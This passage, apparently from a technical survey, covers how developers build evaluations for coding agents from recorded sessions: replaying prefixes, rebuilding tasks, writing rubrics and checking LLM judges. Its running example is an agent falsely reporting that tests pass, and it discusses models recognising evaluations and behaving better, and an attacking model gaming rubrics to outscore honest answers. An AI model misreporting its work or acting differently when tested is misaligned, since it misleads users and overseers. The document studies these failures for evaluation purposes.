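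Deployment Simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse ($p = 0.66$ in a test of whether it was better). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 others. The developer doesn't know before the release which categories will change, and a forecast of a large change may be wrong, as it was for fabricated facts.

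Assuming unchanged rates can't reveal a kind of misbehaviour that didn't exist before. Calculator hacking, for example, first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a simulation of that release and found that it would have caught the problem in advance. However, this is only one success, and it involved a fairly common behaviour that they already knew about.

The researchers could trace where the errors came from. Write $r(X \to Y)$ for the rate when model $X$ answers prefixes from model $Y$'s conversations, and $r(X)$ for the rate when $X$ is in use. Then

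$$\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.2)} = \frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}.$$

The left side is the full forecast error. The first factor on the right compares GPT-5.4 in use with GPT-5.4 replaying its own conversations, so it captures differences between the replay software and the real product. The last factor captures the change in what people ask. The largest errors came mostly from the replay software, and without them the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect they generated the responses with a different pipeline from the one used in production, a mismatch they have since corrected. If that is the explanation, the 21-fold miss was due more to the engineering than to the method, but new forecasts would have to confirm this.

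Replay can't measure very rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, but adds that its experiments couldn't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Developers still need targeted cases for severe failures that are this rare.

### Evaluation awareness

A replay is also harder for a model to recognise as a test than a problem written by hand. Models can often recognise tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then behave better than they would with a real user. A typical benchmark problem is recognisable by its format, for example because it looks like an exam question or requires a file called solution.py.

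Williams and colleagues measured this by showing GPT-5.2 complete sessions and asking whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It labelled 5.38% of real conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.12% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of sessions from each traditional test suite. They also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment. These occurred in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones, but in 26.8% of sessions from a set of tests for scheming.

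In that experiment GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations. When developers replay a failure, the new model usually continues from turns that a different model wrote, and it may notice. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models sometimes recognise that earlier assistant turns are not their own, including in recorded coding sessions. The rate varies a lot between datasets and can depend on hidden formatting left by the replay software. Models also sometimes abandon the approach in the inserted text without saying that anything is wrong with it. A model that passes the claim case might therefore be correcting what it takes to be someone else's work, and might be less careful about its own.

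GPT-5.2's results may not carry over to newer models either. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks before releasing GPT-6 Astra, and the system card reports about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment results. The publication Transformer reported in September 2026 that Astra mentions being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, doubted how much its own tests of the model could show.

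### Replaying public conversations

Only the developer has the private conversations that Deployment Simulation needs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) asked whether outsiders could instead use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to release. They had five OpenAI models rewrite the last response in about 100,000 of these conversations, graded the results in 19 categories, and compared the rates with those in production.

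The estimates were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% of them were within a factor of 11. That is surprisingly accurate for estimates based on conversations two to three years old, but too rough to detect a doubling in the failure rate. For the three models that Williams and colleagues examined, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent production data. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

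The estimates were least accurate where they would be most useful for the coding agent. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger in six categories related to tool use, including misrepresenting work completion, than in the rest. This figure must use a different scale from the 3.6-fold average error they give for all eight misalignment categories, since those eight include the six. Predictions for the six were also significantly worse on a separate statistical measure. Most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools, so they rarely give a model the chance to misreport a test run.

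An outside evaluator also usually can't see a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid that reasoning from the judge, the average error in the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, although estimates of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse.

### What a single turn leaves out

One case in *TraceDance* comes from a scheduled job that checks stock prices. The agent had tried to install a package, and the system refused with an error message suggesting a virtual environment, a separate place for a project's packages. Kimi-K3 responded with a command to create one, install the packages and rerun the script, and the judges gave it an average score of 4.33. Claude Opus 4.8 first checked whether the packages were already available and scored 2.00. It might well have created the virtual environment on the next turn, but the test ended before it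 could. No one ran Kimi-K3's command, so its high score doesn't show that the command would have worked.

This affects some ways of working more than others. Responses that began with a to-do list passed 4.6% of the time, compared with 30.8% for other responses to the same prefixes. In 91% of the responses that began with a list, the model made no other tool call, so the judges had little else to grade. The models may have planned badly or been about to do the right thing.

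A prefix also puts the new model in a situation it might never have reached by itself. A better coding agent would run the tests straight after its edit and would rarely have to decide what to report about tests it hadn't run. Its score on the claim case doesn't measure that improvement. The new agent may also make mistakes that the old one avoided, and no recorded prefix leads up to those failures. This may matter less for forecasting rates in ordinary chats, since Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement.

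Developers can replay more than one step without the original environment. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a "mock" replay in which a new model repeats a whole investigation and receives the tool results recorded the first time. A developer can then check whether the new model draws the same inference at each step and reaches the same verdict at the end. But if the new model runs a command that the old one never ran, there is no recorded result to give it.

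OpenAI's approach for coding sessions is to have another model simulate the missing tool results. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which employees had used Codex. They gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool results and read-only access to network services. A second model then saw a real continuation and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of this extra material. However, both models were versions of GPT-5.4, and the researchers had adjusted both prompts over eight rounds, so a different detector might do better.

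A convincing tool result can also be wrong. If the simulator invents the output of a test run, the developer learns how the agent responds to a plausible list of passes and failures, but not whether the date function works. Somebody has to rebuild the project and run the code to find that out.

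## Rebuilding a user's task so that it can be run again

A rebuilt task lets a new agent do the whole job. The developer gives the agent the programmer's request, working tools and the project as it stood before the session, then grades the result. In the example, the new agent can run the tests on its own fix, so the developer learns whether it ran them and whether the date function works.

### What a log leaves out

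A trace usually covers only a small part of the project. The trace of the false test report contains the function the agent opened and the four lines it changed. It may not contain the test files, the code that calls the function, or the version of Python on the programmer's computer.

Programs that were already on the user's computer appear in a recorded session only in the commands that use them. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents 242 tasks built from recorded sessions. For 179 of them, the session relied on at least one program that the project's dependency files might not list, such as GitHub's command-line tool.

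A session may also call a company database or a payment service with the user's credentials, which a test can't reuse. In *RealClawBench*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) rebuilt tasks from sessions with the OpenClaw agent. They replaced private services with stand-ins that return prepared data, and rejected tasks where this wasn't possible.

The user is also missing from the rerun. The programmer's later messages each responded to what the first agent had just done, so they may not make sense if a new agent does something different.

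An environment that seems to work may depend on things left over from building it. In *BenchMeUp* (2026), agents built test tasks in containers, isolated environments with their own files and programs. In 108 of 198 tasks, a stage that worked in the agent's container failed in a fresh one, most often because the build relied on something the agent had installed or left behind.

### Recovering a project from its trace

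In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the missing files and programs from the trace itself. They sampled 20,000 sessions with coding agents from June and July 2026, of which 14,603 involved code. From those 14,603, an algorithm picked 300 with roughly the same mix of tasks, technical fields and user roles. Screening then cut these to 129 by dropping trivial edits, duplicates, and tasks that needed private files or services nobody could reproduce.

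The system first restores every file whose contents appear in the trace and undoes any changes the original agent made. A model then fills in files that are missing or only partly visible, based on the surrounding code, but it may not alter the visible parts. Public datasets and model weights can be downloaded again.

The system then works out which packages were present at the start by running the recorded tool calls in order. If the original agent used a package successfully before anyone installed it, the package belongs in the starting environment. If the agent installed it partway through, the new agent should have to install it too.

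A model compares each result $a_t$ from this replay with the recorded result $o_t$ and gives the pair a score $m_t$ between 0 and 1, where 1 means that they are identical. The replay score is the mean over the $n$ calls that the model scored:

$$\text{replay score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} m_t.$$

Low-scoring calls show where a file or program is wrong. The system repairs it and replays the session, typically up to three times, before a person checks the result.

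In a trial of the file recovery, human reviewers accepted 38 of 46 rebuilt workspaces (82.6%), but the sample was small and the true rate could be anywhere from about 69% to 91%. In a separate trial of 132 complete environments, the mean replay score rose from 0.8192 before the repairs to 0.9175 after them. The full procedure helped most with environments that started but behaved wrongly, raising the mean score of the hardest group from 0.53 to 0.82. In the easiest group the mean fell from 0.99 to 0.93, so some repairs broke things that had worked.

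A rebuilt task can get a high replay score and still be broken, partly because every call counts equally. If a session has 20 calls and only the test command fails in the replay, the score is 0.95, even though nobody can test the code. The replay also checks only what the original agent did. The agent in the earlier example never ran the tests, so a rebuilt project without a working test suite could score a perfect 1. A more careful agent would try to run the tests and fail, and the developer might blame the agent. Shi and colleagues report that some tasks still lacked core files after the human check.

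### Grading the rebuilt work and revising it

Many requests have no single correct solution, so Shi and colleagues grade the finished work against a rubric with 11 dimensions. Three concern accuracy (50% of the weight), five concern code quality (35%), and three concern user experience (15%). The two with the most weight are whether the work implements the request (22.5%) and whether the code runs (20%). The dimensions came from people's written reasons for preferring one piece of work over another, and experts set the weights.

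Each dimension gets a score of 0, 1 or 2. Two people scored the same 56 pieces of work, and the researchers revised the scoring instructions until the two agreed well enough. A third person then read both sets of scores, inspected the work and set the reference scores. After that, the researchers adjusted the judge's instructions to bring its scores closer to the reference scores. The judge reads the code and sees what happened when another agent ran it.

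The calibrated judge agreed with the reference on whether work was at least partly usable 93.0% of the time, about as often as the human scorers did (92.9%). It was much worse at choosing the exact score, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.173 compared with 0.542 for the humans. That comparison favours the humans, because the third person had seen their scores. But the two humans also agreed with each other (0.341) more than the judge agreed with them (0.144).

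Shi and colleagues then tested whether the grades could help a model improve its work. Other agents turned the judge's criticisms into instructions, and each model revised what it had made. Across 19 combinations of model and harness, the average score rose by 10.05 percentage points. The largest gain was 19.28 points, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the Claude Code harness.

Much of this gain came from having a second try. When the models received only the original request again, their scores still rose by about 4.3 points on average, so the feedback itself added about 5.8. But in the 18 combinations with task-by-task results, about a fifth of the revisions scored lower than the originals.

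The same rubric produced the feedback and graded the revision, so a model could raise its score by adding whatever the rubric rewards. In one task, the user wanted a login service that other programs could call. The first version didn't compile and the revised one worked, which was a real improvement. But the model also added a login page to a service meant for other programs, and two interface scores rose from 0 to 2.

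The 10.05 points come from revising one piece of work. The models' weights didn't change, and the feedback was about a particular project. If the same model received the same request the next day without the feedback, it would return to its first score.

### Removing a change that developers accepted

A company that owns the code doesn't have to guess what was in the files. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi et al., 2026) builds tasks from Meta's monorepo, a single repository that holds the code of many projects. Meta's coding assistant logs when a developer accepts generated code and keeps it in the final change. REAP uses this log to match each request to the resulting code change. It leaves out changes that drew on more than one conversation, and this study used only conversations with a single request.

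REAP then removes that change from the current codebase and gives the new agent the developer's original words. A test is useful for grading if it fails without the change and passes with it. Meta's build system suggests tests that the change might affect, and a model reads each one to check that it depends on the changed code. Two human annotators did the same check on 50 pairs of changes and tests. They agreed on only 70% of the pairs before discussing their answers, and the model matched the answers they settled on 86% of the time.

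REAP runs the remaining tests three times with the change removed. The first two are warm-up runs, because the build system often fails at first for unrelated reasons. REAP keeps a test if it fails the third run and the log shows no known infrastructure error. An earlier version made its first selection from a single run and admitted tests that later passed even when the agent had changed nothing, which inflated the scores.

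The resulting benchmark, Harvest, has 132 tasks. Five models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of them, averaged over three runs. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were within about one percentage point, too close to rank the three. Jha and colleagues also compared harnesses on Harvest and found that developers' notes about the codebase raised a basic harness's score by 6.4 points but didn't help a more advanced one.

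Every Harvest task comes from a session whose code the company accepted. Sessions in which the agent made no progress and the user gave up therefore never become tasks, although a developer looking for failures would want those most. The tests also check only the code, so the developer still has to read the trace of the new run to see whether the agent misreported test results.

### Why the tasks expire

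A developer can usually restore and run an old version of a small open-source project. Jha and colleagues explain that this fails in a large monorepo because services such as code search cover only the latest code, old versions of command-line tools expire after 30 to 365 days, and some indexes that the build system needs last only days or weeks.

REAP therefore works on the current code, but its tasks still expire, because other people's edits to the same files eventually make it impossible to remove the old change cleanly. The benchmark would keep shrinking if nobody rebuilt it from recent sessions.

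Rebuilding keeps the tasks close to current work, but it makes scores from different months hard to compare. If one version of an agent solves 50% of the March tasks and the next solves 55% of the June tasks, the agent may have improved or the tasks may have become easier. To find out which, the developer can run the old version on the June tasks, or compare the two versions on the March tasks that are still in use.

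*BenchMeUp* warns that a task's environment decays as packages and repositories change, but a stored snapshot of the container avoids most of this. A frozen task still becomes less useful as users' requests change, or if its public solution ends up in training data. Lv and colleagues freeze each release of their benchmark and build later ones from new logs.

### Merging several sessions into one task

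REAP covers only single requests, so it leaves out a common way of working, in which a programmer starts with a rough idea and adds requirements along the way. SessionFarmer, which Lu and colleagues built, tries to recover the whole piece of work. Of its 298 tasks (242 public and 56 from a company's private repository), 87.6% depend on something the user said after the first message, and about 14% span more than one session.

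The system starts from commits, which are changes a programmer has saved to the project's history. It links neighbouring commits if they are at most 24 hours apart and the same session was open during both. An open session may have nothing to do with the code, so a model reads each session alongside the changes and must judge it relevant in all three votes. Two more model calls each divide the commits into pieces of work with a single goal, and the system keeps a piece only if both calls choose the same start and end.

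Another model writes a single task description from all the relevant conversations, citing the user's messages for each requirement. Lu and colleagues tested how much context this step requires, using 34 tasks that spanned several sessions. Descriptions written from the opening message alone covered 26% of the requirements, compared with 54% for those written from the first session and 75% for those written from all the sessions.

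Most of the original changes (57.9%) didn't touch any tests, so a model has to write new ones. SessionFarmer checks the new tests against copies of the correct solution that each deliberately break one requirement. It also has an agent attempt the task without seeing the solution, which can expose tests that reject a valid alternative.

This second check matters because the first drafts of the tests were far too strict. On 30 tasks where the checks led to changes, the drafts rejected 68% of the correct solutions by GPT-5.6 Terra and 81% of those by GPT-5.5. The revised tests still rejected 34% and 49%, and they accepted more of the incorrect solutions (24% and 30%, up from 8% and 13%). A stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, judged which solutions were correct, so these rates are estimates.

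The best of 12 combinations of model and harness, Kimi K3 in Codex, solved 39.3% of the public tasks. The tests probably counted some correct solutions as failures. The task descriptions seem more reliable than the tests. Four engineers reviewed 28 private tasks drawn from code they had written, and accepted the boundaries of the work in 94.6% of reviews. They accepted the description in all 52 reviews that reached that step.

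### Simulating the user

A merged description gives the new agent everything at once, which the real user never did. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the conversation and has a language model play the user. The model is given what the original user wanted and what prompted each of their later messages. After each of the agent's turns, it can ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement or ask the agent to check something outside the project. It stays silent unless the new agent's work calls for a response.

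The benchmark has 109 tasks, and the researchers measured both success and how often the simulated user had to correct the agent. An explicit correction counts as 1 and a hint as 0.2. Claude Opus 4.8 did best among seven models, solving 63% of the tasks with an average correction score of 1.38. MiniMax-2.7 did worst, solving 40% with a score of 2.17. Models that solved more tasks generally needed less correction (a correlation of −0.92).

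People found it hard to tell the simulated user from the real one. Four annotators compared pairs of conversations and mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of 312 judgments, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the simulator conveyed only 71% to 74% of the original requests, by the researchers' own weighted measure, so an agent may lose points for missing a requirement it was never given.

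The scores also have a ceiling below 100%, since the original solutions passed only about 78% of the time. This is partly because the rubrics include things that finished code can't show, such as explaining the change to the user. The simulator's information is also limited. A programmer who believed the false test report never objected to it, so the simulated version has no recorded objection to repeat.

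### Comparing fidelity, coverage and cost

The five systems preserve different parts of the original session:

| System | What the new agent starts from | Tasks built | How long a task lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace2Eval | Files and programs inferred from the trace | 129 from 14,603 coding sessions | As long as the saved container works |
| Harvest (REAP) | Current code with one change removed | 132 from tens of thousands of code changes | Until the change can't be removed cleanly or the tools expire |
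| SessionFarmer | An earlier version of the real code, with a merged description | 242 from 5,851 sessions | As long as the saved container works |
| SWE-Together | An earlier version of the real code, with a simulated user | 109 from 11,260 sessions | As long as the container and the simulator stay the same |
| RealClawBench | A reconstructed workspace with stand-ins for private services | 281 from 110,170 sessions | Frozen releases, with new ones from later logs |

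The yields aren't directly comparable, because Trace2Eval and RealClawBench deliberately took small samples. The comparison between SessionFarmer and SWE-Together is fairer, because both started with the same 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat. SessionFarmer made 242 tasks from them and SWE-Together made 48. A company working with its own code may get a higher yield, since SessionFarmer built its 56 private tasks from only 375 sessions.

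Every design that depends on running code leaves out some kinds of work. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) examined 4,782 sessions in JetBrains programming tools. New features and bug fixes make up 93.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, but they accounted for well under half of the messages in the longer sessions. The other messages included requests to explain code, make a plan or review something, which often leave no program to test.

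A benchmark can also be unrepresentative even when its measured features match real traffic. The final RealClawBench tasks closely match the original sessions in task type, number of turns and use of tools. But quality screening removed 83% of the cleaned sessions, and the remaining tasks may be clearer or easier than the rest. The best of 14 models solved 65.8% of the final tasks. *K-Bench* (2026) avoids this selection by rebuilding nothing and using judges for all the grading. Prefix replay, as in *TraceDance*, also covers work that nobody can rebuild, but only one turn at a time.

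Building a task automatically is fairly cheap. SessionFarmer used about 18.2 million input tokens and 1.8 hours of machine time per finished task, including the candidates it discarded, and most of those tokens were cached text the models had already processed. Lu and colleagues contrast this with FrontierCode, a benchmark written by people, which took more than 40 hours of work per task. Checking and the revisions that followed used more than two thirds of SessionFarmer's tokens, so skipping the checks would save a lot of money but produce much worse tests.

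### Which tasks can serve for training

A rebuilt task can also be used to train a model if it resets automatically and a program can grade it. SessionFarmer and RealClawBench suit this best because they have both saved workspaces and automatic tests, although SessionFarmer's tests would sometimes reward incorrect work. SWE-Together needs a simulated user and a judge for every attempt, which makes training slower and the grades noisier. Trace2Eval also has saved containers, but its judge's exact scores agree too poorly with people's scores to be a reliable reward.

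Harvest's tests would also work as a reward for reinforcement learning, but that typically needs thousands of tasks, and Jha and colleagues have hundreds. A pipeline that keeps producing new tasks also makes it easier to keep a held-out set, because the developer can train on one month's tasks and test on the next month's.

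## Writing the rubric and checking the judge

A project's tests can show whether the date function works, but they can't grade what the agent tells the programmer about its work. For that, the developer needs a rubric and usually a judge to apply it, and mistakes in either distort the score.

### From a failure to weighted criteria

A rubric can start from a note made while reading the trace, such as "says all tests pass, never ran them". Turning this into "the agent is honest about its work" would leave the judge to decide what honesty requires. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of finance and law questions, requires each criterion its experts write to cover exactly one aspect of the response and contain everything a grader needs to apply it. Its negative criteria describe things a good response shouldn't contain.

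A short rubric for the date bug might look like this:

| Criterion | Type | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The report correctly states whether the agent ran the tests after its last edit | Positive | 3 |
| The report describes the change to the date function | Positive | 1 |
| The report gives the command for running the tests | Positive | 1 |
| The report states a test result that doesn't appear in the trace | Negative | 4 |
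| The report expresses doubt about a result that the trace clearly shows | Negative | 1 |

The usual score adds the weights of the positive criteria that the response satisfies to the weights of the negative ones it avoids, then divides by the total weight:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{i \in P} w_i s_i + \sum_{j \in N} w_j (1 - v_j)}{\sum_{i \in P} w_i + \sum_{j \in N} w_j}.$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the response satisfies positive criterion $i$, and $v_j$ is 1 if it shows the fault in negative criterion $j$. Suppose the original agent described its edit and falsely reported passing tests. It earns 1 point for the description and 1 for not expressing needless doubt, so it scores 2 out of 10. An agent that describes the edit, admits that it hasn't run the tests and gives the command scores 10.

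An agent that says only "Done." scores 5 out of 10, because it avoids both faults. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses a formula that gives no credit for avoiding faults. It subtracts the weights of any faults from the points for positive criteria, divides by the positive weight alone, and raises any negative result to zero. "Done." then scores 0, but so does the false report, which would otherwise score −0.6. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) keeps the negative values. If they are kept, the *Autorubric* formula ranks the responses to a given case in the same order as the formula that gives "Done." 5 out of 10, although averages over many cases can differ. If they are raised to zero, an agent that makes a false claim can score the same as one that says nothing, which matters if the developer later trains on the scores.

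The weights need checking too. If the agent runs the tests, sees two failures and reports that everything passed, it can still score 6 out of 10. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) measures this problem as the largest share of the score that a response can keep after failing one essential criterion. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) instructs the judge to reweight negative criteria so that each one deducts at least as many points as the answer could gain from the positive criteria it guards. Raising the weight for an invented result from 4 to 5 would meet that rule here, but the dishonest agent would still score 55%. Failing any response that invents a test result may be simpler.

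### How widely a rubric should apply

A rubric for a single case can specify the function, the tests and the acceptable responses, but each case needs a new one. A rubric for a type of failure, like those in *TraceDance*, applies to every trace with that failure, such as a false test report. It also gives the developer enough graded responses to estimate how often the judge is wrong. With a rubric for a whole product, such as the one Shi and colleagues calibrated against human scorers, the developer can grade sessions that nobody has examined, but its categories have to be broad.

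Broad scoring categories can hide serious failures. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The agent's judge could mark down a conversation for intent, brand voice or personalisation. Human reviewers found 30 recurring problems, half of which fitted none of these categories. For example, the agent sometimes lost track of the cart or mishandled a customer's confirmation of an order.

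The judge had often detected such problems. In 220 test conversations, it wrote 114 notes about the cart or the confirmation step and filed 113 of them under brand voice. None of the notes caused a conversation to fail, because the check that could block a release tested only for crashes and a few fixed conditions. Better categories would have helped people sort the notes, but somebody also had to connect the scores to the release decision.

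### When a program should do the grading

If the trace shows whether a criterion was met, a program is usually the better grader. For the date bug, it can check whether a test command follows the last edit. It gives the same answer every time, and confident wording doesn't affect it.

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine practitioners build graders with EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and writes candidate checks for them. The participants generally preferred code for checking formats, counts and required phrases, and a judge for vaguer criteria. One participant sometimes preferred a judge because it could handle output in an unexpected format.

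A program can also enforce the wrong reading of a criterion. The participants were testing a prompt that extracts names from tweets, and all of them wanted to exclude hashtags. One meant that "#Nike" shouldn't produce an entry, while another wanted the entry "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both participants code that looked for the symbol, which suited only the second. A script that searches for one common test command would likewise wrongly flag an agent whose project uses a different one.

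Many criteria can't be written as code. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), an editing model could assign criteria to automatic checks, but it found none of the 75 suitable. Criteria for coding agents are probably easier to automate because the agents' traces record commands and results.

For the criteria that remain, asking the judge about them together can distort its answers. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that the verdict on one criterion changes with the other criteria in the request, even when the response stays the same. Rao and Callison-Burch's software therefore makes a separate call for each criterion. It also requires a short explanation and lets the judge answer that it can't assess the criterion. Separate calls cost more, since five criteria and three judges mean 15 calls per response.

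### Why criteria change during grading

Shankar and colleagues noticed that people needed criteria to grade outputs, but that grading changed their criteria. They called this criteria drift. Participants added criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants began by rejecting any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entries be proper nouns. One of the two gave some bad grades to stay consistent with earlier ones. The other recommended making everyone look at 20 or more examples before choosing criteria.

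The developer of the coding agent would probably have the same experience. The criterion might begin as "the agent ran the tests before saying that they pass". Then the developer finds a trace in which the agent ran the tests, edited another line and reported the old result, so the developer adds "after its last edit". In another trace, the agent ran only one of twelve test files, so the criterion may need another revision. Each revision can change the grades of earlier responses, so the developer has to regrade them before comparing scores.

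Some of these changes may make the rubric worse. Accepting "most" instead of "all" could be a sensible correction, or it could lower the standard to what the model already produces. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people revised their criteria after seeing outputs, and asks how much such changes improve the criteria and how much they just fit those particular outputs. One way to find out is to test the revised rubric on traces that weren't used to revise it.

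*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares attempts at the same task and looks for differences that no criterion covers. Suppose a user asks for a column of totals in a spreadsheet. One attempt enters formulas and another pastes in the finished numbers. A rubric that checks only the numbers scores them equally, although the pasted totals won't update when the data change. The system also looks for criteria that fail good work, that every attempt passes, or that a judge can't decide from the evidence.

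On 259 spreadsheet tasks, the system's rubrics passed 29.5% of wrong outputs, while rubrics the same model wrote from the task and the original spreadsheet passed 42.6%. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of studying attempts, because the system also had information from the reference solution. In a separate test, Hasanbeig and colleagues repaired rubrics using attempts from three families of models. Reviewing agents judged 11 of 19 repairs to be improvements and 4 to be harmful. Some of the harmful repairs made the rubric accept a mistake that all three models had made.

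### Rubrics written by models

Developers with thousands of cases will want a model to write the rubrics, but its rubrics can be poor. In *RubricBench* (2026), two people chose the better of two responses in 100 cases. They were right 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% with rubrics by Gemini. When Gemini was the judge, its accuracy fell from 83% with human-written rubrics to 54% with its own, close to guessing. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026), which studied legal work, attributes the problem to models ranking criteria badly, even though they can generate enough relevant ones.

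*Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) selects criteria by testing how each one affects responses. Suppose the question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and a model proposes the criterion that the answer must check the options in at least two steps. The system writes an answer that meets this criterion, then removes the steps. The edited answer looks worse without its explanation, so the criterion seems useful.

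The system then writes the best answer it can without meeting the criterion. Here, it solves the problem in one step by identifying 29 as the only option not divisible by 3. Adding a second step doesn't improve the answer, so the system rejects the criterion. A criterion enters the rubric only if meeting it improves the response in both comparisons.

Across nine sets of response pairs, these rubrics identified the better response 79.24% of the time, compared with 71.07% for rubrics that the same model wrote directly. Without the independently written alternative, accuracy fell to 76.11%. The gain was small on one of the two coding sets (68.49% compared with 67.12%). Yang and colleagues warn that the model comparing the responses may misjudge complex code, and suggest running the code as well. They also trained three small models with the rubrics as a reward. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct,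 improved from 51.90 to 58.56 on the Arena-Hard benchmark, compared with 54.05 when it trained on directly written rubrics.

A rubric that usually picks the better response may still reward a dishonest one. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 169 tasks. Each has a small set of documents and a question that presses for a conclusion the documents don't support, so an honest answer has to explain the problem. A model writes a rubric from the question and documents. Claude Opus 5 then reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible, and Claude Haiku 4.5 grades it alongside a prepared honest answer. The attack succeeds if Opus 5's answer scores at least as high as the honest one and breaks a list of rules about what the documents allow it to claim. Opus 5 also checks whether the answer breaks those rules.

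One task required a single figure for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain Covid-19 outcomes, although the documents gave no such figure. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full marks on one criterion for answering 0.0%, on the grounds that there had been no prevention trials. The attacking model answered 0.0% and scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

On 150 of the tasks, the attack succeeded against 8% of the rubrics by Opus 5 and 26% of those by GPT-5.4-mini, with nine other models in between. On 45 tasks that the researchers selected for difficulty, the rates ranged from 36% to 98%. Telling the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the rate for Opus 5 from 36% to 22%, and for Sonnet 5 from 67% to 49%. No attack succeeded against rubrics based on the researchers' own list of rules, as expected, because the checker used the same list.

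The attack success rate depends heavily on the checker. With the same 45 rubrics, answers and grades, it was 33.3% with Opus 5 as the checker, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates also come from deliberate attacks. In a small test without an attacker, another model wrote five answers to each of 18 tasks without seeing the rubric. Thirteen tasks had at least one honest answer, and in all 13 the highest-scoring answer was honest.

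The false test report resembles the tasks with insufficient evidence, because the user wants to hear that the tests pass and the trace contains no test result. On those tasks, attacks on rubrics by three Claude models succeeded 52% to 60% of the time. However, a developer who starts from a recorded failure already knows which claim the trace doesn't support, and can add that claim to the rubric as a negative criterion, no matter who writes the other criteria.

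### Comparing the judge with people

The developer checks a judge by having people grade a sample of responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, then comparing the two sets of grades. A single agreement figure can be misleading. If 95% of the responses are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 95% of the time but never catches a failure. The developer therefore needs to measure both sensitivity, the share of good responses that the judge passes, and specificity, the share of bad responses that it fails.

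Human annotators also disagree with each other, so a reasonable target is for a judge to agree with them as well as they agree among themselves. The judges in *TraceDance* did at least that well after a correction for chance.

A judge's agreement with reference labels can vary a lot between criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash grade 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. It matched the reference label 87.0% of the time on factual accuracy, which was a yes-or-no criterion. On four criteria with several levels, such as helpfulness, it matched the exact level only 38% to 58% of the time, though it was usually within one level. Overall, it was too lenient. In another test, on chemistry answers, adding five graded examples to the judge's prompt raised its accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%. The examples corrected 54 wrong decisions but made 32 correct ones wrong.

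Agreement between several judges can't replace the human sample. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, clarifying the rubric without human labels made the judges agree more with each other, but not with people. A developer can still catch some bad judges without labels by reversing a criterion and checking whether the verdict changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) did this with 1,000 medical conversations, and the verdict flipped in only 16.8% of cases with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so a few may have been faulty, but that is unlikely to explain most of the verdicts that stayed the same.

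### Correcting a measured pass rate

Once the developer knows the judge's error rates, simple algebra gives a better estimate of the true pass rate. Let $\theta$ be the true share of good responses, $q_1$ the judge's sensitivity and $q_0$ its specificity. The judge passes good responses at rate $q_1$ and bad ones at rate $1-q_0$, so the observed pass rate is

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

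Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

If the judge passes 90% of good responses and 20% of bad ones, then $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.8$. An observed pass rate of 60% therefore means a true rate of $0.4/0.7$, or about 57%.

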